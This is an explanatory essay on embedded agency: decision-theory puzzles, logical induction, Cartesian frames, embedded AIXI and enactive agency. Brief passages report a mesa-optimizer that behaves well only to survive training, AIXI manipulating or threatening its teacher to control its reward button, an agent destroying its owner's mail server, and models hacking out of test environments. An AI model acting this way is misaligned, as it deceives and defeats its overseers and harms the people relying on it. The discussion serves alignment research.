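An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it keeps whichever it takes. It looks for a proof that taking the five is better, and takes the ten if it doesn't find one. If it searches for long enough, it takes the five, even though the five isn't better.

The trouble comes from one statement, S: "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if the agent takes the ten it gets 0." Suppose S has a proof. The agent will find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the five. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets five dollars. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if S has a proof, S is true.

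The agent has both programs, so it can work through this argument itself and prove that if S has a proof, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, a formal system that can prove this conditional for a statement can also prove the statement. A system can therefore prove the conditional only for statements it can prove anyway. Since the agent has proved it for S, S has a proof. The agent finds that proof and takes the five.

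The logic contains no error. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true only because the agent never takes the ten, and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. The mistake is to use such statements to compare actions. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. More thought does harm here, because an agent that gave up its search early would take the ten by default.

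The agent may look rigged because it treats the two bills differently, so Demski and Garrabrant consider another agent. This one searches for any proof about what both actions yield, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better action. In the simple universe above, it takes the ten, because it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But the universe can be rewritten to do the same thing in a more complicated way. The proof of the bills' face values then has to work through the complications, while the spurious proof can bypass them. The agent finds the spurious proof first because it is now shorter.

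### Uncertainty and forced exploration

According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent's uncertainty about its next action often doesn't prevent the spurious argument in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that is 95% sure it is in the problem can go through the same argument within that 95%. This answers a common reply that no real agent is certain of its next action, since its hardware can always fail even if it knows its program perfectly.

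Uncertainty also makes the division possible, but the answer may not be sensible. In one of their examples, an agent nearly always takes the path on the left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, say one time in a million. The agent can now calculate what to expect if it goes right, but in every such case it is also malfunctioning. Going right therefore looks terrible, and the agent mistakenly avoids it however good the path is.

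A more practical remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random, say one time in a hundred. Over a thousand rounds of the five-and-ten problem, it would randomly take each bill about five times and see what it gets for each. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the rest.

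Exploration works well for dollar bills but can go wrong when others are predicting the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. The interviewer may not hold a theft against the agent if it happens only as a random experiment, either because they can't foresee it or because they don't think a single lapse is worth punishing. The agent would then learn that stealing benefits it. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the program and not hire it. Exploration shows what happens when the agent does something unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a rule.

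Without exploration, an agent can keep a false belief forever by never testing it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that embedded agents may be especially prone to this. An ordinary agent might believe that a certain door leads to disaster and so never open it. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence about the world can also believe that any departure from its routine is a sign that it lives in a bad world. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic routine in any deterministic environment, some beliefs of this kind make the routine look best.

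Exploration can break the habit, but random actions are sometimes dangerous. Some exploring agents have been proven to end up acting optimally, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that such an agent may still cripple itself along the way, because every action is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

### The view from outside

Anyone looking at the five-and-ten problem from outside can see that the agent should take the ten. This can make the right comparison between actions seem obvious and the agents in these examples seem just badly designed.

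But whoever sets the problem from outside has an advantage over any embedded agent. They have already separated the agent from the world, leaving a hole where the agent goes, and can try different agents in the hole to see which does best. According to Demski and Garrabrant, most of the problem is solved once this division is made. An embedded agent can't observe what would have happened if it had acted differently, because it didn't. Perhaps "correct" counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened) exist only for an outsider, and an embedded agent has to invent its own.

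Demski and Garrabrant accept that this may be so but reply that the puzzle remains, because intelligent agents do *something* to make decisions in the real world. Someone who knows they will take the ten may find it strange to imagine taking the five, and might even think, "I'd have to be blind!" They still see that taking the five would be worse, and they take the ten. The proof-searching agent has an equally absurd belief about taking the ten, but this belief keeps it from finding out that the ten is better.

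This reply shows that there is something to explain, but the explanation may not be a neat theory, since people may rely on a large stock of habits and experience. Formal proposals exist, including one by Meulemans and colleagues in which the agent is uncertain which program it is running.

### Copies and predictors

Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. In the five-and-ten problem, which belongs to decision theory, the agent fails even though its goal is very clear.

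Decision theory also has to cover agents that are copies of each other. Suppose two robots with the same program and the same experiences must separately choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. A robot that treats the other's choice as fixed will refuse, because it gets 1 more by refusing whatever the other does. But two identical robots will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each, which favours cooperation. Whether a robot should count the other's choice as partly its own depends on where it sets the boundary between itself and the rest of the world.

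An agent may also do better by choosing a rule in advance than by choosing the best action when the time comes. For example, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and can show it to Bob or keep it hidden. Bob then gives his honest probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If the card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But Bob knows how Alice thinks, so if she shows every low card, he can tell that any hidden card is high. She then loses a dollar on each high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents.

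In updateless decision theory, a proposal by Wei Dai, the agent always does what its earlier self would have committed it to doing, so Alice would keep her low card hidden. But the earlier self has to foresee every situation that might arise, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

### Goals stated in the wrong terms

AIXI learns by ruling out worlds from a complete list. Emmy can't store a complete model of even one world, because it would have to include a complete model of Emmy. Her model may also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still being built by people who will read the map and then prove it wrong. The problem of embedded world-models is how to reason under these conditions, and it affects goals as well as beliefs.

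A designer usually states a goal in terms of the things in an agent's model of the world, or its ontology. If the agent then adopts a better model, those things may no longer be in it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designer defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent then can't tell how well it is meeting its goal.

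De Blanc worked through a much smaller case on a computer. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost square. Its sensors tell it only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's method looks for a translation between the two models that makes their predictions about moves and sensor readings match as closely as possible.

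He ran the search ten times from random starting points. In the best result, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle square corresponded about equally to the old second and third squares. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other square had 0, as most people would expect.

The example is easy because the agent can see when it has reached the right-hand end. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about a half. It is hard to say whether that is right, because the old goal doesn't cover the case. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

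AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal, maximising a reward signal, stays the same however its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and the signal is only a stand-in that the agent may try to manipulate. People seem to cope differently. Demski and Garrabrant point out that what people value belongs to a high-level picture of the world, which a new theory of matter doesn't change. Someone who learns that a friend consists of quantum fields still cares about the friend. It is less clear what would happen if the high-level picture itself changed.

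### Handing a goal to a successor

A cleverer Emmy is an improvement only if she still pursues the same goal. Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can hand its goal to a more capable successor. The successor might be a machine the agent builds, or the agent itself after years of learning. The two cases are not deeply different for an embedded agent, because its future self is just another part of the world.

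The agent can't check a successor by predicting everything it will do, because if it could, it would have little need for a successor. People often handle a mild version of this problem, as when someone visiting a new city plans the route in advance and leaves the details to their later self. Making this trust precise runs into Löb's theorem again. If an agent trusts its successor because they use the same proof system, it has to accept, for every statement, that if the system proves the statement, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove every statement, including false ones. An agent that trusts its successor for no reason can avoid this contradiction, but it may put off a task forever because it can always do the task later. Meulemans and colleagues still list safe self-modification as an open problem.

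The goal itself is hard to pass on, because people can rarely write out everything they want. They use a measure instead, but a measure tends to stop working once people use it to control things. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest players will usually be less good than their height suggests. Strong optimisation can also lead to unusual cases in which the measure is barely related to the goal.

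One proposed safeguard is the quantilizer, an agent that optimises less. The designer starts with a source of actions for which the measure is wrong by no more than $c$ on average. The agent then picks at random from the best fraction $f$ of those actions, as ranked by the measure. On average, the measure overestimates the chosen action by at most $c/f$. A smaller $f$ gives actions that score higher on the measure, but it weakens this guarantee. If $c$ is 0.1, the limit is 1 for an agent that picks from the best tenth and 10 for one that picks from the best hundredth.

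The agent may also tamper with the measure. AIXI's programmers could try to teach it what they want by pressing a reward button whenever they like what it does. But an agent that maximises reward would do better to take control of the button. Hutter thought an AIXI robot probably wouldn't drug itself, because it would die and lose its future rewards. But he listed manipulating or threatening its teacher as a way for it to get more reward.

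Hiding the button inside the agent doesn't help if the agent still aims to get it pressed. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that predicts the outcome of each plan and scores that outcome with its current utility function. A plan to tamper with the function gets a low score because the tampering achieves nothing under the current function. This removes the motive to tamper, but the designer has to supply the right function. If the function depends on what humans want, the agent might still give people a drug that makes them want only the drug, because that want is easy to satisfy.

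### Parts with other aims

Emmy is made of parts, and those parts can also cause her problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that builds houses and needs a part to design the stairs. If that part is built only to design good stairs, nothing makes it leave room for a bedroom. But if it has to consider the whole house, there is little point in dividing up the work. Subsystem alignment is the problem of making such parts work toward the whole agent's goals.

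Designers can give the parts they write a suitable aim. Machine learning instead searches through a vast number of possible programs and keeps what scores well. The resulting program may itself search for ways to reach its own objective, in which case it is called a mesa-optimizer. Demski and Garrabrant compare this with evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced people, who want many other things. A mesa-optimizer that detected that it was in training might score well only to survive the training and then behave differently.

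Testing can't rule this out completely. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that should print only 1s, where a single 0 would be a disaster. Some programs print 1s for an extremely long time before printing a 0. As programs get longer, the longest such delay grows faster than any formula a computer can evaluate, so no testing schedule calculated in advance would catch every such program. This is a worst case in which the tester can't understand the code.

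### Whether the puzzles matter for trained models

Language-model agents don't normally choose by searching for proofs about their own code, and one offered the two bills would presumably take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant didn't predict otherwise. Their concern is that the basic concepts of agency break down in simple embedded cases, and that developers who rely on those concepts will be in a bad position to understand powerful systems. They write that they are not imagining future AI systems written in formal logic, or real systems that cause problems because they are "bad at counterfactuals".

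They don't argue this at length, and it would be hard to test. They also note that human brains evolved without anyone understanding these problems, so it must be possible to build a capable agent without solving them, though perhaps not one whose behaviour its builders can foresee.

In one respect, language models resemble Emmy more than AIXI does. Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers train many models to predict the next piece of text, whether it records an observation or the model's own action, so these models learn to predict their own behaviour too. Their theorems about such predictions apply to ideal agents whose hypotheses include the true world, with the agents themselves in it. The theorems don't show how close ordinary training can come to this.

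In current agents, the effects of being embedded are easier to find than the paradoxes. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that destroyed its own mail server while trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It did not account for its owner losing the use of the server too. The agent used the server to communicate with the world, but the server was also part of that world, and other people relied on it. This looks like a lack of common sense, and a more capable model might avoid the mistake without any new theory of agency.

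Test environments are meant to give an agent fixed channels like Alexei's screen and controller. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that AI agents left their test environments in 2026. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), researchers in a separate British test deliberately gave the models internet access, and afterwards were not yet sure how far an agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

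## Formal models of reasoners that are smaller than their world

Emmy can't store a complete model of her world or work out everything that follows from what she knows. Several mathematical theories describe reasoners with similar limits, and each drops a different assumption about the idealised agent. Logical induction lets a reasoner be unsure about mathematics. Cartesian frames let the boundary between agent and environment move. Embedded versions of AIXI include the agent in the worlds it considers. The "big world" view in reinforcement learning drops the assumption that an agent could fully model the true world.

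### Prices for unproved statements

If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. Probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Logical Induction* to show that standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. A reasoner that ignored the requirement until it found a proof would still need some probability that the digit is a 7 in the meantime.

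"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 10% is a price of 10 cents. Each day the reasoner sets prices for statements in a formal language, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a program that places buy and sell orders based on each day's prices, and the reasoner has to accept those orders.

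Older arguments for probability theory also rely on bets. They show that a reasoner whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But by this standard, anyone who knows one more mathematical fact than the reasoner can take its money, so only a reasoner that knows all of mathematics is safe. The logical induction criterion is weaker, requiring only that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its orders for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

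To state this exactly, let $T_i$ be the trader's orders on day $i$, and let $\mathbb{W}$ be any way of labelling statements true or false that the theorem prover has not ruled out by day $n$. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set of possible values of its holdings,

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with the theorems proved by day } n \Big\}$$

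is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the price of a statement keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader can repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. If the swings went on forever, the trader's profits would be unlimited, so a logical inductor's price for each statement must eventually settle. (A trader that bought ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand would not count, because its possible losses would also grow without limit.) Garrabrant and colleagues use similar traders to prove that the final prices obey the laws of probability.

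A logical inductor can also provably become confident in true statements before the theorem prover proves them. If an efficient program produces an endless series of true statements, the inductor learns to price the $n$th one close to $1 by day $n$, even if its proof comes much later. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest. Where there is no pattern to find, the inductor uses frequencies. If no efficient program can predict the digits of π, its price for "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as $n$ grows.

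The paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, limiting each one's losses to a fixed amount. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change smoothly with the price. If the combined trader buys a share at a low price and sells it at a high one, it does neither at some price in between. Any trader that could make unlimited profits would bring the combined trader unlimited profits too, and the prices prevent that.

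Logical inductors can also reason about themselves. One example is the statement "on day $n$, the reasoner will price this statement below 80 cents." The statement is true and worth a dollar if the price is below 80 cents, and otherwise it is false and worth nothing. As $n$ grows, the reasoner's prices for such statements get so close to 80 cents that it can't predict which side of 80 the exact price will fall on, and it treats the chance of "below" as about 80%.

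A similar vagueness lets the reasoner trust its own future judgement, which Löb's theorem makes hard for a system based on proof. If a logical inductor learns that its price for a statement will later be above 70 cents, it will already price the statement at about 70 cents or more. This holds only in the long run, and only if the inductor learns the later price approximately. If it knew the exact price, it could see that the statement about 80 cents was false whenever that statement's later price was above 80 cents.

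Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They don't give its running time, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. They also prove that no computable formula can predict how long any logical inductor will take to become nearly sure of a provable statement. Such a formula would let a computer decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and doesn't estimate how much computation a given task needs.

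### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't choose actions. According to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), using its prices as the probabilities in expected utility theory fails because of the same trouble with counterfactuals that appears in the five-and-ten problem. The agent would need prices for the outcomes of actions it never takes, and no bet about those outcomes would ever pay out. Occasional random actions would fix this, but Oesterheld et al. don't think a theory should require rational agents to act at random.

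Their own theory uses only the rewards an agent actually receives. The agent faces an endless series of choices, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward, which is between 0 and 1. It also has a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward for it. The first condition on the agent is that, in the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than its rewards. The second is that if it keeps rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than its own estimate, it must also keep testing that hypothesis by following its advice, and the total shortfall between promised and received rewards in those tests must grow without limit.

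An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction before every choice. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that predicts too much reward runs out of money and stops winning. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even those with bad records are eventually tried again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run it doesn't distort the agent's estimates.

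Oesterheld and colleagues test the theory on a choice that no all-knowing agent can make consistently. The safe option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows it will pick the safe option, it also knows that the other is worth more, so it should switch. But if it knows it will switch, it should switch back. An agent that learns from rewards instead settles on the safe option almost every time. The hypothesis "take the safe option and get 0.5" is right every time, so the agent can reject it only a limited number of times. After that, the agent's estimate of its reward must be at least 0.5, and its actual rewards can match that on average only if it almost always takes the safe option.

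The same argument applies to a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem. A hypothesis that recommends taking the ten-dollar bill and predicts a reward of ten dollars is right whenever the agent tries it, so the agent can't keep believing that the ten is worthless.

This requires the agent to have slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a certain time can't run within that time, although the extra time can grow as slowly as one likes. Two such agents playing each other can learn to cooperate, even in a game where each would do better in any single round by refusing to cooperate. But the theorem behind this result allows almost any outcome in which both players get more than they could guarantee for themselves, so it doesn't predict that they will cooperate.

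As with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the long run, and these agents also ignore how their current choice affects later ones. The theory therefore suits irreversible decisions poorly. A rover that tests a hypothesis by driving off a cliff cannot use what it learned in later rounds. Under bounded optimality, where the goal is to find the best program a machine can run, the fall would count against the program from the start. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that bounded-optimal programs are generally hard to design, while they can build their own agents for any listable set of hypotheses.

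### Drawing the boundary as a table

Oesterheld and colleagues still assume a clear division between an agent that picks options and a world that returns rewards. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, treat this division as one of many ways to describe the same world. A Cartesian frame is a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

where $A$ is the set of options for the agent, $E$ the set of options for the environment, and $W$ a set of possible worlds. The dot stands for a function that gives the world resulting from each pair of options. One can write the whole frame as a table, as in this umbrella example from Garrabrant's 2020 slides on Cartesian frames.

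| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave the umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it's sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The table has no utilities or probabilities and doesn't represent eyes or hands. The agent's rows alone determine what it can do and see.

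An agent controls a fact if it has one row in which the fact is true in every column, and another in which it is false in every column. A walker who can't see the weather has only the first two rows. This walker controls whether they carry an umbrella but not whether it rains. A walker with all four rows also controls whether they have the right equipment for the weather, since the third row guarantees this and the fourth prevents it.

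An agent observes a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact. More exactly, for any two rows, there must be a row that matches the first in the worlds where the fact is true and the second in the worlds where it is false. The walker with four rows can observe rain, because "take it only if it rains" combines the first two rows in this way, and every other pair can be combined too. The walker with two rows can't observe any fact that is true in some worlds and false in others.

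No agent can both control and observe the same fact. Suppose the walker, who controls whether they carry an umbrella, could also observe whether they carry it. Then the model would need a row for the policy "if I carry the umbrella, do what I'd do if I left it at home, and if I don't carry it, do what I'd do if I took it." A walker following this policy would carry the umbrella if and only if they didn't carry it. No row can represent such a policy, so the walker can't observe whether they carry the umbrella.

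In this theory, observing something means having information about it before choosing. People can see the umbrellas they are holding, but they don't observe them in this sense, because their choice settles whether there is an umbrella. Garrabrant points out that, at the extremes, an agent that decides everything observes nothing, and a bystander with only one row counts as observing everything, since it has no choices to adjust.

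The definitions also give strange results if we add a third column in which a meteor strikes before the walker is born, so that all four rows of that column contain the same world. The walker then controls nothing, because no row guarantees an umbrella in every column. They also count as observing the meteor, even though they never existed in the world where it hits. Garrabrant's remedy is to ask what the walker controls assuming there is no meteor.

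The same four worlds of umbrella and weather allow other frames. Swapping the rows and columns of the first two rows makes the weather the agent and the walker its environment. We can also treat the walker and the weather as a single agent that can pick any of the four worlds, which leaves nothing for the environment to determine. Moving the choice of weather back into the environment restores the walker's two-row table.

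The walker is then a subagent of the pair, just as a player is a subagent of a team, because from the player's point of view the other members are part of the environment. An agent can also become a subagent of its earlier self by giving up options. A walker who has resolved not to check the weather has only the first two rows, and is a subagent of the walker with all four. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild prove that every case of subagency in their theory breaks down into these two steps, committing to fewer options and dividing the remaining choice among members of a team.

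A reasoner that is smaller than its world also needs to leave things out, and Cartesian frames allow for this. For example, suppose someone can ask for chocolate or not, in a place that has either apples or oranges and may also have chocolate. A table that records which snack they get needs four columns, one for each combination of fruit and chocolate availability. If they like both fruits equally and the table records only how much they enjoy the snack, it needs just two columns, one with chocolate available and one without. Savage worried about this kind of simplification because the best choice in a coarse description may not be the best in a more detailed one. Frames define exactly how the two descriptions are related, but they don't guarantee that the best choice is the same in both.

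The theory also gives no rule for choosing a frame. Garrabrant assumes that the agent can freely choose any row, but the puzzle was how this could be true of an agent that can read its own program and see that it will take the ten. The theory describes an agent's options once someone has drawn a boundary, but doesn't explain what makes them real options.

### Putting AIXI inside its world

AIXI considers only worlds that don't contain it. The simplest fix is to have it predict its own actions too, but Wyeth and Hutter showed that an adversary can keep this modified agent from learning a very simple world. Some of the programs that AIXI considers eventually stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter also showed that if we rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic world,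 even against the adversary. They doubt that this result extends to worlds that involve chance, but the question is open.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their most extreme model, the agent is only a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Neither its channels nor its program is protected, since the machine can overwrite its bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter think this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

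A harder problem appears when the world contains other agents of the same kind. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies that the other might be using. The first player works out the best reply to everything on its list, but that reply may be missing from the second player's list. If the second player adds it, the second player's best reply may change to one missing from the first player's list, and so on. A Bayesian's predictions are sure to approach the truth if the Bayesian gave the truth some probability at the start, a condition theorists call having a grain of truth. To meet it, the players need lists large enough to include the best replies of players who use those same lists.

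Reflective oracles provide such lists. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "is the chance that this program prints a 1 greater than one half?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. Such a program could ask about its own output and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. The definition therefore lets the oracle answer at random when the chance is exactly the number in the question. In this case the oracle says yes half the time, so the program prints a 1 half the time, and the chance is exactly one half. Logical inductors handle the statement about 80 cents in much the same way, by settling on the boundary value.

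With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can include agents like itself. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein showed that a program can approximate such an oracle, with answers that eventually settle down. Wyeth and Hutter call this version of AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, mainly because this result suggests a program that gives better answers the longer it runs. No one has shown as strong a result for AIXI itself. The approach's serious limitation is that the ideal agent still has unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter find it unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve its own thinking.

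Meulemans and colleagues instead give their agent hypotheses that each describe a whole universe, including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. To make this consistent, they prove that a predictor exists which can reason about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor. This predictor is an alternative to the reflective oracle.

An agent of this kind can learn about others from its own behaviour. In the example of the two robots, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a robot thinks the other will make the same choice with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $2q$ from cooperating and $q + 3(1-q)$, or $3 - 2q$, from refusing, so it should cooperate if $q$ is more than 3/4. For an exact copy, $q$ is 1, but Meulemans and colleagues also have in mind agents that are merely similar, such as several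 AI systems built on the same base model.

The preference for short programs makes their ideal agent expect agents to be similar from the start. A program for a universe with two identical agents has to describe the agent only once. If that description takes 100 bits, the program can be almost 100 bits shorter than one for a universe with two unrelated agents of the same complexity. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shorter program starts with vastly more weight, although experience can still overturn this preference.

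This reasoning treats a choice as evidence about what others will do, even if the choice has no effect on them. Many decision theorists object that a robot should consider only what its choice causes, and on that view refusing is always better. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent that is part of the world can't treat its own decision as an outside intervention. They prove that their agents, given a grain of truth, end up close to an equilibrium in which each does best by its own beliefs. Those beliefs can include false ones that the agent never tests, which weakens the guarantee.

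### When no model is big enough

Meulemans and colleagues' agents model themselves as part of the universe, but they still consider every computable universe in full, so they are hardly small. In 2024 the reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the claim that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent can't expect to have the true world among the worlds it considers, so it has to rely on approximations and keep revising them.

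Researchers often model an agent smaller than its world by restricting the agent, for instance by limiting its memory. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) questions whether such restrictions capture the idea. In its proposal, the environment's own dynamics simulate the agent, much as a game character's thinking might run on the same computer as the rest of the game. The environment then necessarily has more capacity than any agent in it, however large, even without an imposed limit on the agent. This is close to Orseau and Ring's model of an agent as bits on a tape, but it has a different purpose, which is to explain why an agent should never stop learning.

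A small agent has to decide what to remember. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore has the agent compress its history into a small, finite set of abstract states that still supports nearly optimal decisions. For example, if tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, a walker planning for tomorrow can forget the weather on earlier days. The paper also suggests that a bigger model may not be enough by itself, because agents often meet environments that differ in size or complexity from those they trained in.

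*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The latter holds that as neural networks grow, they converge on the same representation of reality, partly because they tend towards simple explanations of their data. If so, an agent could train in a learned simulation of the world and then work in the real one without further training. If the big world hypothesis is right, the agent will have to keep choosing what to learn and what to forget. According to the same work, much of the older research is implicitly based on the big world hypothesis, and much of the recent research on the platonic representation hypothesis.

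The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to if the world is large but its rules are simple. A small agent could then know the rules and still be unable to work out their consequences. For example, a chess player can know all the rules, which fit on a page, and still be unable to work out the best move.

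## Enactive agency: making and maintaining oneself

In the models so far, someone else supplies both the agent and its goal, as the engineers did for Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter. Nobody designed a bacterium, yet it seems right to say that sugar is good for it and poison is bad. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself or it will fall apart, and on the enactive account, things are good or bad for it depending on whether they help or hinder this.

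### From autopoiesis to adaptivity

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the idea in the early 1970s and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell produces itself, unlike a car factory, which produces something else. The cell's chemical reactions make the molecules that take part in those same reactions, as well as the membrane that keeps the molecules from drifting away.

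In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch brought this line of thought into cognitive science and named the enactive approach. They held that what an organism is and does helps determine what its world contains. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium only because of how the bacterium's metabolism works. They rejected the view that a mind's main function is to represent a world that is already there.

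Autopoiesis by itself is all or nothing, since a cell either keeps producing itself or stops. It doesn't distinguish a healthy cell from one that is alive but in trouble. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) adds adaptivity to account for this difference. An adaptive system near the limit of what it can survive responds differently depending on whether it is moving towards or away from that limit, and so turns back before reaching it. Because of additions like this, *The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) describes "autopoietic enactivism" as a potentially misleading name for the current theory.

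The usual example is a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient, a behaviour called chemotaxis. The bacterium swims in a straight line for a while, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so on average it moves towards the sugar.

The bacterium's metabolism has operational closure, meaning that each of its processes depends on at least one other and helps to keep at least one other going, though the network still needs sugar from outside. It is also precarious, because any of these processes would run down without the support of the rest. The swimming is adaptive, since it takes the bacterium away from places where it would starve. Enactivists call the result sense-making, meaning that sugar has value for the bacterium because its metabolism needs it.

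Emmy, the embedded agent, has parts that can break, but she could have the same goal if they were unbreakable. On the enactive account, the bacterium has goals only because it can fall apart. One reader of Ammann and Bagiński's dialogue couldn't find this difference between embedded and enactive agency.

Other views are also called enactive but put less weight on self-production. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's sensorimotor enactivism explains perception as a practical grasp of how sensations change when one moves. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's radical enactivism holds that the most basic kinds of mind have no representational content. Both stress the constant interaction between an organism and its surroundings, but neither treats self-production as the source of an agent's goals.

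### Three conditions

Many definitions of an agent use terms that themselves need defining. For example, Russell and Norvig's AI textbook counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This definition doesn't explain what makes something an action. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the most exact enactive definition. It starts from a description that few people would dispute: an agent is a system doing something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. It draws three conditions from this description and argues that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

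The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Gravity holds a planetary system together, but astronomers still decide what to count as part of it. A cell makes its own membrane, so its boundary does not depend on an observer's choice.

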